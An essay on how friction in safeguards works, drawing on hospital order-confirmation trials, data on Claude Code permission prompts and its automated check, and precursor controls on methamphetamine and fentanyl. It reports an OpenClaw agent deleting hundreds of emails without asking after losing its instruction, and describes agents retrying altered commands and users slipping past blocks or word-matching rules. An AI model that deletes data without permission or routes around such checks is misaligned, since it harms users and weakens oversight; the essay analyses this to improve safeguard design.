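An interlock can check whether a database has a backup, but only the user can confirm that they want to delete it. A designer can ask them to click "approve", retype the database's name, or carry out the deletion themselves. These options require different amounts of thought and effort. No trial seems to have compared approving an AI agent's action with doing it by hand, but a large randomised trial in hospitals has compared clicking with retyping.

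### Clicking against retyping in a hospital

Clinicians who order drugs and tests by computer sometimes do so in the wrong patient's record. Voluntary reports had suggested only about nine of these errors a year at the average hospital, so Adelman's team first needed another way to count them. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) describes their software, which searched for orders that a clinician placed for one patient, promptly cancelled, and then placed for another. The team checked 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. By this measure, clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders.

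From December 2010 to June 2011, the team randomly assigned 4,028 providers to one of three groups and recorded 901,776 ordering sessions.

| Group | Extra step before ordering | Odds of a cancel-and-reorder event, compared with no extra step |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 1 |
| One-click check | See the patient's name, gender and age, then click once | 0.84 (confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98) |
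| Re-entry | Type the patient's initials, gender and age | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |

The click cut the odds by 16%, and retyping cut them by about 40%. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The real effects may have been larger. About a quarter of the events weren't errors, and an identity check wouldn't affect a clinician who had a good reason to cancel an order and place it for someone else. If neither step changed those events, the click prevented about 21% of the real errors and retyping prevented about 52%.

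However, the measure counts only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes. The most dangerous errors are those that nobody notices, and the trial can't show whether retyping prevents them equally well. This matters when judging whether retyping is worth the time. Suppose that a click takes one second and retyping takes five, and that clinicians do one or the other for every order. Per 100,000 orders, the click prevents about nine errors, taking three hours of clinicians' time for each. Retyping prevents about 23, at six hours each. Six hours is a lot of time to prevent an error that the clinician would have corrected anyway, but very little to prevent a drug from going to a patient it could kill.

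Retyping a patient's initials, gender and age probably works better than clicking to confirm because people can click without reading. To type those details, they have to know or look up whose record is open. A clinician who is thinking of an elderly man may then notice that the record belongs to a young woman.

Some hospitals have reduced the same error without adding any effort. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that in a children's hospital system, the odds of the error were 40% lower when the record included a photograph of the patient. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* also reports fewer errors with photographs, in a study of more than 2.5 million orders. Columbia University describes a newborn unit that replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with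 "Wendysgirl Jackson", after the mother's first name, and cut the odds by 36%.

These studies weren't randomised, so patients with photographs may differ from those without, and the newborn unit could have improved for other reasons. Still, the studies suggest that much of the benefit of retyping comes from making it obvious which patient the order is for. A software company could similarly give its live database and its test copy clearly different names.

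### A limit of one open record

Another safeguard, which let clinicians open only one patient record at a time, made them do more work and had no detectable benefit. In the 2013 study, most wrong-patient orders followed an interruption. Clinicians said they sometimes switched to a second record to deal with the interruption, then placed the next order there by mistake. American guidance from 2016 therefore recommended the one-record limit.

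*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) tested whether limiting how many patient records clinicians can open at once reduces errors. Of 3,356 clinicians at a New York health system, half could open one record at a time and half could open up to four. According to The Hospitalist, the two groups' error rates didn't differ significantly in emergency departments, on wards or in outpatient clinics.

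The trial wasn't a strong test, because clinicians who could open four records still had only one open in 66% of their ordering sessions. The limit could make a difference in only about a third of sessions. If it had halved the errors in those, and errors were equally common in the rest, the total would have fallen by 17%. But *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that several later studies without random assignment also found no benefit. Clinicians under the limit also described risky workarounds, such as logging in as a colleague or giving verbal orders. The revised guidance drops the recommendation.

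The limit forced clinicians to close one record before opening another, but it didn't make them check whose record they were in, so they could still have the wong one open. Extra effort seems to prevent mistakes when it makes people look at the thing they might get wrong, but otherwise it gives them a reason to work around the requirement.

### What Claude Code users do with permission prompts

A permission prompt in an AI coding tool is closer to the one-click check. Claude Code's manual mode requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic published data on users' responses in August 2026, when it made its automated check the default on most subscription plans. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work.

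Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of prompts. The rejected plans aren't all dangerous, because people also turn down a plan when they prefer another approach. But a plan describes the work in terms that users can compare with what they asked for, and users are asked to approve plans far less often than commands.

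Many users have stopped the approval prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, almost half of the tool's command-line users had written a rule that let it run some commands without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is much the same.

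To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals below, the 800, and the 6; the other numbers are calculated by subtraction.

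| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. Requiring each command to pass both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is six more than the automated check stopped alone, a gain of about half a percentage point.

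The testers also blocked only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The commands that the model failed to recognise may have been harder for people to recognise too.

People might catch more of the dangerous commands that the check misses if they saw fewer prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and at that rate they would catch 20 of the 116 that the check missed. But if the user can overrule the check with one click, some of the 800 commands that testers approved and the check blocked could still run, although people would presumably be more careful with a command that the software had just flagged as dangerous.

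### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own files are at stake may read more carefully, or may be in more of a hurry. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the share of real accidents that the check would prevent may differ from 89%.

Anthropic was studying a product it sells, and it notes that customers who use the check produce about 25% more code changes. It gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, told Anthropic that the check had blocked something in about 10% of sessions. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's figures, accepted that tired users click "OK" without thinking, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% and asked for independent confirmation.

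Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the check and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then strengthened the check. The new version missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, it caught about half of the ones the old version had missed.

The company also examined real sessions flagged by its safety systems. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may do different work. But the automated check did better in both, and the gap in the experiment is so large that only extreme bias could reverse it.

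### Why people stop reading

About 17% of testers blocked the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. That looks like habituation, or responding less to something the more often it happens. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates describe different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

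*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids this problem by following the same 400 programmers over time, across 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As the programmers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The changes hadn't become any smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The programmers may have approved more partly because they had learned, correctly, that some agents were reliable. But a reviewer who wrote fewer comments for this reason would still be less likely to spot a bad change from one of those agents.

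Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had also come to click through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. This is a problem for any tool that learns from past answers which actions to allow, because it would treat approvals given without thought as deliberate choices.

Approval prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (a few reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The paper covers only reported cases, so it can't show how often prompts fail.

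According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), asking people for approval more often can make them less safe, because every harmless prompt uses up attention they need for the dangerous one. For a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent takes one dangerous action late in a long session. If the tool asks about every action, the user always sees the dangerous one but blocks it only 5% of the time. If the tool asks about so few actions that the user is still fresh, the user blocks 17% of the dangerous actions they see. The selective tool is then safer as long as it asks about the dangerous action more than 29% of the time (5 divided by 17). If it asked 80% of the time, the user would block nearly 14% of such actions instead of 5%.

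People supervise agents much better when problems are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and other everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated check, and the third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

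The people who set rules did worst, blocking only about 40% of the actions that overstepped. The differences Yan reports imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60%, and the automated check about 54%. The people who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

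The 60% rate is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all describing everyday actions, and should have rejected more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Most real sessions are more like Anthropic's test, because people would soon stop using an agent that misbehaved a third of the time.

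Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. It also cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step, which is reasonable as long as they can stop the agent in time.

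### Making the user name the target or run the command

Some designs require more than a click. Amazon's service for building agents, for example, has a confirmation option, in which the user approves an action, and another option that returns control to a person, who can change the details before the action runs.

Anthropic divides the rules that Claude Code's automated check applies to dangerous commands into two levels. A "soft" rule blocks a destructive action unless the user has specifically asked for it. A "hard" rule, such as the one against sending secrets outside the company, blocks an action even if the user has specifically asked for it.

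The soft rules are the closest thing in the tool to the hospital's re-entry step, where a clinician types the patient's initials, because both make people identify what they are acting on. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the example of a force push, which overwrites the shared copy of a project's history. Telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block. The user has to name the branch, the line of work the agent will overwrite, and this approval normally covers one action.

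But the tool also offers easier ways to get past a block. A user can open a list of blocked actions and mark one for retry with a single keystroke. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool returns to ordinary approval prompts.

Even a hard rule doesn't always make people run the command themselves. They can press a key combination to leave auto mode, have the agent try again, and approve the ordinary prompt that follows. That takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading the command. Only a "deny" rule, which blocks the agent in every mode, leaves the user to run the command by hand.

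Many websites use re-entry for deletions. GitHub, where programmers store shared code, makes people type a project's name before they can delete it. No trial appears to have measured how many mistaken deletions this prevents, so the hospital result is the best available guide. It is an imperfect guide because the dialog often displays the name, and users can copy it without thinking. Designers could leave the name out so that users have to recall or look up what they are deleting. A fixed word such as "delete" is less useful because users soon type it out of habit.

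An AI agent that controls a web browser can read the project's name and type it into the confirmation box, so the step no longer slows the person down or makes them check what is being deleted. The agent may also be able to delete the project through a programming interface, where the dialog never appears. Requiring someone to retype the name therefore works only if they have to do it somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on their phone.

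### Handing logins and payments back to the user

Agents that use the web often have to stop at a login page or a checkout, and companies differ on whether the user must then act or merely approve. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's browsing agent couldn't sign in or pay, and the task ended when a site required either. Notebookcheck reports that the agent gained a sign-in form on 25 August. According to the current version of OpenAI's documentation, the user types the password into this form and the model can't see the password. Google gives the rules for Chrome in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

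| Step | OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, current | Google Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | The task stops | The user types the password, and the login lasts for later tasks | With permission, the browser's password manager signs in |
| Paying | The task stops | The agent asks for confirmation | The agent may ask the user to finish the payment |
| Creating an account | Sign-in unsupported | The agent asks for confirmation before account commitments | The agent may ask the user to do it |
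| Sending a message | The agent asks for confirmation if it would be hard to undo | The same | The agent aims to ask for confirmation |

Having the user log in by hand mainly protects the password. It also makes the user pause before the agent enters an account, but only the first time, because OpenAI keeps the session open until it expires. During that time, the agent can go back into the account without the user typing anything. If the purpose is to make people consider what the agent is about to do, the manual step has to come just before every payment or message.

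According to OpenAI's documentation, users now confirm payments at the point where the task used to stop. Google still lists final payments among the steps it may hand back to the user, but Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that saved logins let people take over less often. These changes make the products more useful, and a company that insisted on manual steps would probably lose customers to one that didn't. But neither company's documentation includes data on how many bad purchases each design prevents.

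Google also says only that the agent "may" hand a payment over to the user, and warns that it can mistakenly complete a purchase without permission. Some of Chrome's confirmations are firmer because they don't depend on the model's judgement. 9to5Google reports that the browser checks addresses against a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent visits one.

### An instruction to ask first can disappear

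In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages without asking. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

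Yue said the agent lost her instruction to ask first during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction, the model no longer has it. This hadn't happened when Yue tried the agent on a small practice mailbox before giving it her full inbox.

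The instruction was only text in the conversation, and nothing in the email system required her approval. Anthropic's documentation warns that the company's automated check has the same weakness. The check treats a user's "don't push" as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation each time, and compaction can remove the message. The company recommends a deny rule when the user needs a guarantee.

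Like an interlock, the rule has to be in software that the agent can't change. The simplest version is to give the agent an email account that can read and file messages but can't delete them. Alternatively, a separate program can hold every deletion until the user approves it. Yan built a program like this that sits between an agent and its tools and forwards each request, blocks it or asks the user about it. Unlike the restricted account, it relies on an AI model to work out what each tool does, and the model correctly identified the main type of action for 90 of 100 unfamiliar tools.

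Rules that match particular words are easy to bypass, even by accident. A Claude Code rule that requires approval for any command starting with "git push" doesn't apply if the agent puts an extra option between "git" and "push". After a refusal, an agent may try another form of the command.

Even when an approval step is reliably enforced, people can get used to the prompts and stop considering them. A program that required Yue to approve each email deletion separately would have shown her hundreds of prompts, and after the first 50 she might have approved anything. A better program would request approval once, show how many messages the agent would delete, and keep them in a recoverable folder for a month.

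### Clicking is not the same as doing

The Claude Code experiment tested approval by clicking, and its testers never had to run a dangerous command themselves. The result therefore shows that approval prompts are weak, but not that a manual step is any better. Other experiments on agents mostly compare one way of approving with another. For example, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each saw one of four prompt designs and judged 12 actions.

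*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing approval of an agent's actions with doing the work by hand. It looked at how often people fell for deceptive website designs, such as a box already ticked in the company's favour, when they did tasks themselves or supervised an agent that did them. Supervised agents avoided these tricks better than agents left alone, but supervising narrowed people's attention and took mental effort. People who did the tasks themselves also fell for tricks, through shortcuts and habit. The study was about manipulative websites, so it doesn't show whether somebody would notice a destructive command while typing it.

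If retyping worked as well on commands as it did on hospital orders, people would stop about 40% of the mistakes, the value used for *d* in the careless group in the earlier worked example. If a click stops only about 15%, friction averts 105 units of harm among careless users instead of 280, and 15% of all harm instead of 23%. Even 40% is less than half the share that Anthropic's automated check caught, so a manual step makes more sense as an addition to the check than as a replacement. It would be most useful for actions whose danger depends on what the user wants, which the check can't determine.

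A rule that makes people run the command themselves may achieve less than 40%. The agent will usually write the command out, and the user can paste it into another window without reading it, which takes longer than a click but requires no more thought. The extra work would stop some actions because people wouldn't bother, including legitimate ones. But these steps should be rare compared with prompts, so people may not get used to them as quickly.

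A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning programmers to approve dangerous commands with a click, type the name of the target, or run the command by hand, with real but replaceable files at stake. If a click stops 13.6% and doing it by hand stops 25%, about 200 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, fewer in total than Anthropic has already tested. The researchers would also need to count how many legitimate tasks people gave up and how many people switched the safeguard off after the trial.

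## How determined people get round friction: the case of methamphetamine ingredients

Having to retype a patient's initials can stop a clinician from making a mistake, but it wouldn't stop someone who has decided to break the law for money. One of the longest attempts to use friction against such people involves methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant that illegal producers have often made from ingredients in ordinary medicines. The United States began restricting those ingredients in 1988, and researchers have since tracked the effects on laboratories, prices and hospital admissions.

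### The shortage of 1995

Only large industrial plants make the key ingredients, so the government can cut off illegal producers without finding each of them. In mid-1995 it severely disrupted the supply. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

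The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and drug arrests took longer but were approaching their earlier levels within 18 months. If admissions fell by half immediately and then recovered steadily over those 18 months, the action prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. That is a substantial benefit, but much smaller than anyone would have expected from the first few months.

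Producers recovered partly because each rule left something out. The 1988 law covered the ingredients in bulk powder but not in finished medicines. Later laws covered more products, but until the mid-2000s they exempted some forms of packaging. According to Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg's *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013), each federal measure led producers to switch to whatever remained unregulated, and many American labs came to use cold medicine from ordinary shops. Exemptions spare people with colds the inconvenience of the rules, but determined producers will look for such gaps.

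### Limits on buying cold medicine

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines. Shops had to keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and could sell each customer only a limited amount. Most of these states also required identification, and 24 required a record of each sale. A 2006 federal law imposed similar rules nationwide.

States restricted sales at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare monthly changes in states that had already done so with changes in states that hadn't yet. The laws reduced the number of labs by 36% but domestic production by only about 25%, because small labs were the worst affected. The researchers found no increase in the drug's price, no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, and no change in drug arrests. They concluded that people were getting methamphetamine made elsewhere,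 which fits official reports of rising imports from Mexico.

Imports may not have replaced every lost dose, however. A 2010 government assessment attributed roughly 80% of American consumption to Mexican imports. If domestic labs made the other 20%, cutting their output by a quarter would reduce total supply by only 5%, even if nobody found a substitute. Drug tests might easily miss a change that small. The domestic share may have been larger when the laws took effect, but the limits probably could never have reduced use by much.

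The fall in the number of labs didn't last either. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, counts "lab incidents", which include discoveries of dumped waste and equipment as well as working labs. There were over 24,000 incidents in 2004, about 7,000 in 2007 and more than 15,000 in 2010. Officials gave two main reasons for the rise.

A new technique let users make small amounts of methamphetamine for themselves. From 2008 to 2011, more than 87% of the labs whose capacity police recorded were in the smallest category. The number of incidents exaggerates how far production recovered, because a user's home lab counts as much as a factory.

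The other was "smurfing", in which producers or brokers recruit people to buy the legal amount at several shops and then pool the purchases. The recruits included students, elderly people and homeless people. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100. People who bought the ingredient this way kept buying it even though the limits had made it at least four times as expensive.

### Blocked sales and false identities

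Many states responded by linking shops' sales records, so that software could refuse a sale to anyone who had reached the limit. In 2011 the main system blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, or 2.7% of those attempted. Yet lab incidents rose about fivefold between 2007 and 2011 in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest, according to GAO's figures:

| State | Tracking began | Lab incidents, 2007 | Lab incidents, 2011 |
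|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |

Incidents were rising in much of the South and Midwest, so these numbers don't show that tracking made the problem worse. Without tracking, the rise might have been larger. The numbers do support the earlier point that counting blocked attempts overstates the harm prevented. A producer whose buyer reaches the limit can send somebody else, and one person can buy under several names. In Tennessee, police found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system had blocked only one of their purchases.

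Blocking sales also had an unexpected drawback. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that allowed sales over the limit but reported the buyers, which gave police a suspect and sometimes grounds for a search warrant. Officers told GAO that it became harder to identify the people involved once the software refused such sales.

### Requiring a prescription

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription. In Oregon, lab incidents had already fallen by almost 63% from their 2004 peak before the law took effect. In GAO's statistical model, the law was associated with a further fall of more than 90%, after adjusting for other factors, but two earlier studies found no such effect. Incidents also fell by 76% in California and 94% in Washington state from 2005 to 2011, although neither required a prescription.

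Mississippi provides a better test because it passed its law abruptly, while the number of labs was rising. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014), in *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, compared the state with a weighted average of other places, mainly Kentucky, Tennessee and Washington, D.C., chosen to match Mississippi before the law. Over the next two years, police found 1,209 small labs in Mississippi, 65% fewer than the 3,500 in the weighted average. When the researchers repeated the analysis for every other state except Oregon, none showed as large a fall. The researchers found no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

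The 65% may be too high, because some activity moved across state lines. Buying groups from Mississippi began going to pharmacies in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee. If some producers also moved to Tennessee, they would have raised the number of labs in the comparison. After neighbouring states joined the tracking system, people with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases there, though some were surely buying the medicine to treat colds. Arkansas and Alabama later extended the prescription requirement to most Mississippi residents who tried to buy there. In the harm formula, extending the requirement reduces *s*, the share of people who do the same harm another way.

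Having fewer labs is a benefit even if nobody uses less of the drug. Labs catch fire, explode and contaminate homes. Police reported more than 21,000 children affected by them from 2002 to 2011. In Mississippi, the number of such children fell by 81% in the law's first year. Cunningham and colleagues cite nationwide costs in 2005 of $29 million for cleaning up labs and $32 million for injuries and deaths at them. Together these were about a quarter of 1% of the $23 billion that methamphetamine cost the country that year. But these figures exclude foster care, and Tennessee alone spent about $70 million over five years on children removed from homes with labs.

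### Production moves to Mexico

Mexico introduced its own controls from 2007. Cunningham and colleagues mention these as another reason why American labs recovered, since restricting producers in one country helped those in the other. The recovery didn't last, because Mexican groups switched to ingredients that were easier to obtain and harder to control, and the Americans could not compete with their purer and cheaper product, according to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico’s domestic market*.

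By 2019 police were finding only 890 labs a year in the United States. If the purpose was to close American labs, controls and foreign competition had together succeeded. But the drug had become more dangerous. Midgette and Reuter report in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets* that recent seizures averaged nearly 98% purity, compared with 20–70% around the turn of the century. Deaths from methamphetamine overdoses rose by 18% a year from 2009 to 2022. In 2021 there were more than 12,000, and another 20,000 that also involved fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid.

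Midgette and Reuter suggest that the controls may have spurred innovation by making the old production methods impractical and giving large producers a reason to invest in new ones. If so, the friction eventually increased *h*, the harm per attempt. But they also point out that demand for cocaine was shrinking and American states were relaxing their cannabis laws, which gave trafficking groups other reasons to look for a new product. Nobody can say how much of the improvement in methods would have happened without the controls.

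Methamphetamine is still widely available. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) reports that overdose deaths from all drugs were falling, but still lists methamphetamine among the drugs killing too many Americans. Users also switch from one drug to another. *Meth surge hits Palm Beach County as rising cocaine prices push users* (Hussey, 2026) reports that federal agents in that part of Florida see an unprecedented surge in methamphetamine and blame the rising price of cocaine.

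### Fentanyl: one control that failed and one that probably worked

Until 2019, small Chinese suppliers sold fentanyl online and posted it to American buyers. China then banned its manufacture and sale, and American seizures of fentanyl in the post fell by 93% in two years. But Midgette and Reuter found no visible effect on the American market as a whole. Production had moved to Mexico, where groups made it with chemicals that often came from China.

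Restrictions on those chemicals seem to have worked better. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, report that deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and that the annual rate of fentanyl deaths had fallen by over a third by the end of 2024. According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, they think a shortage of fentanyl probably drove the decline, and the restrictions most likely caused the shortage. Deaths and indicators of supply also fell in Canada, which has very different drug policies, so changes in American treatment or policing are a less likely explanation.

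A third of 76,000 is about 25,000 deaths a year. If the shortage accounts for even half of the fall, it prevents more than 12,000 deaths a year while it lasts. Producers can still use other chemicals and methods, and they may recover as methamphetamine producers did after 1995. But the decline has already lasted longer than many experts would have expected, and a later recovery wouldn't undo the benefit to people who survived in the meantime.

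### Five ways round an obstacle

Drug producers responded to friction in four general ways, and software makes a fifth much more powerful.

| Response | Example from the drug trade | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Split the act into permitted pieces | Buying the legal amount at one shop after another | Records that sellers share |
| Pay others to bear the effort | Recruited buyers | Finding the person who collects the results |
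| Change the method | Mexican producers' switch to other ingredients | Rules that cover the alternatives too |
| Move to an unrestricted supplier | Pharmacies in the next state, and imports | The same rule in every place |
| Solve the obstacle once and share the solution | Production methods published online | Repairs that reach every user |

Blocking one way around a limit can push people toward another. Sales records shared between shops stop one person from buying too much at several of them, but they don't stop ten recruits who each stay within the limit. A rule against splitting purchases therefore raises the demand for hired buyers. A producer has to find and pay them, and any of them may talk to the police. Someone who delegates tedious work to an AI agent avoids most of that effort and expense, and has no accomplice who might talk.

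Changing the method requires skill, at least for whoever does it first, but changing supplier may not if somebody else already offers the product. A person who switches from a restricted AI service to an open-weight model is in much the same position as a Mississippi buyer who crosses into Tennessee, though switching models takes less effort.

Sharing a workaround reduces a safeguard's friction more than anything else. Recruited buyers have to go back to the shops for every new batch, but one skilled person may find a way past a software safeguard and put it into a program or a few lines of text that others can use. The safeguard was meant to slow down every user, but now only the first person has to do the work. If that work takes 200 hours and 10,000 people use the result, the effort averages little more than a minute each, and none of them needs the skill.

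The drug trade has a weaker version of this. Midgette and Reuter list the online spread of simpler production methods among the causes of fentanyl's rise. But people who read about those methods still had to obtain chemicals and equipment and do the work themselves, whereas a shared program can do the work for its users.

Sharing can also help the defender, because a published workaround shows a company what to repair. If the safeguard runs on the company's own servers, one repair stops that workaround for everyone using it. The result then depends on how quickly the company repairs each weakness and how quickly others find the next. A repair doesn't help with software that people have already copied to their own machines.

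### How often crime moves elsewhere

Research on ordinary crime suggests that friction doesn't just move harm around, although the drug trade alone might give that impression. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. Crime appeared to have moved in 26% of the evaluations' 574 checks for side effects, while in 27% it also fell where the measure didn't apply. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction from the measure.

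Criminologists call such an unplanned reduction a diffusion of benefits. It can happen because offenders don't know exactly where a measure applies, so they avoid the next street too. Or they may decide that finding another target isn't worth the effort.

Crime could also move beyond the streets that researchers usually check. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of measures covering larger areas, found that displacement was uncommon there too. The earlier result is therefore less likely to have come only from looking too close to the original site, although a study of a whole city can still miss crime that moves to another city.

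*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a newer review from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers work published up to March 2021. It found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%), and signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 that looked for that. The 55% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 26%, because the CREST review counted a study as positive if the study found any displacement, while Guerette and Bowers counted each check separately.

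CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. This is less certain than the percentages make it look, because different sets of studies tested for each, and researchers may be more likely to test for diffusion when they have already noticed it. The older finding that the two are about equally common seems safer.

These reviews mostly cover crime that moves from one place to another. Of the 38 studies in which CREST found displacement, 28 involved a change of location. Researchers know much less about how often offenders change their methods or bring in other people, as drug producers did. The reviews are therefore good evidence that a locked gate won't send every burglar next door, but they give little reason to expect that an organised business won't find a way round a restriction.

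### Why organised markets adapt

Friction can stop a particular drug producer permanently without stopping production for long. When a lab closes, its customers still want the drug, so other producers can earn money by supplying them. A shortage also raises the price, which increases the reward for finding a way round the restriction. This differs from burglary, where there are usually no customers waiting for someone else to take over when a burglar gives up.

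Organised producers can also afford solutions that an individual can't, because they spread a one-time cost over thousands of sales. They can pay for help from people whom the obstacle doesn't affect. CREST reports that after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. They already had access cards and knew how to avoid the checks, so traffickers no longer had to get past the new barriers themselves.

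Competition then favours the producers who adapt best. The American limits on ingredients hit small labs hardest, while large Mexican producers gained market share. A safeguard can therefore eliminate most offenders and leave the most capable ones with more business.

The value of *s* changes as markets adapt. In the months after the 1995 action, few users could find a substitute, and hospital admissions fell by half. Eighteen months later, most of them evidently could. A trial that ended after three months would have found a large effect, and one that began two years later might have found almost none. An estimate of how well a safeguard works against organised fraudsters therefore needs a date, and the company has to measure again after the fraudsters have had time to respond.

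## Friction against people who misuse AI on purpose

Methamphetamine producers had to visit shops, recruit buyers and run laboratories, and governments could make each step harder. But someone who misuses AI can have it do much of the work. How much friction remains depends on which parts of a harmful project still need a person. Researchers have started to measure this by giving people the same task with and without AI.

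### Laboratory work with and without AI

AI helps beginners most when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Participants with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

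On these tasks, the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. Safeguards made little difference, and almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. Some participants had tested AI models before and may have been better than most people at prompting them.

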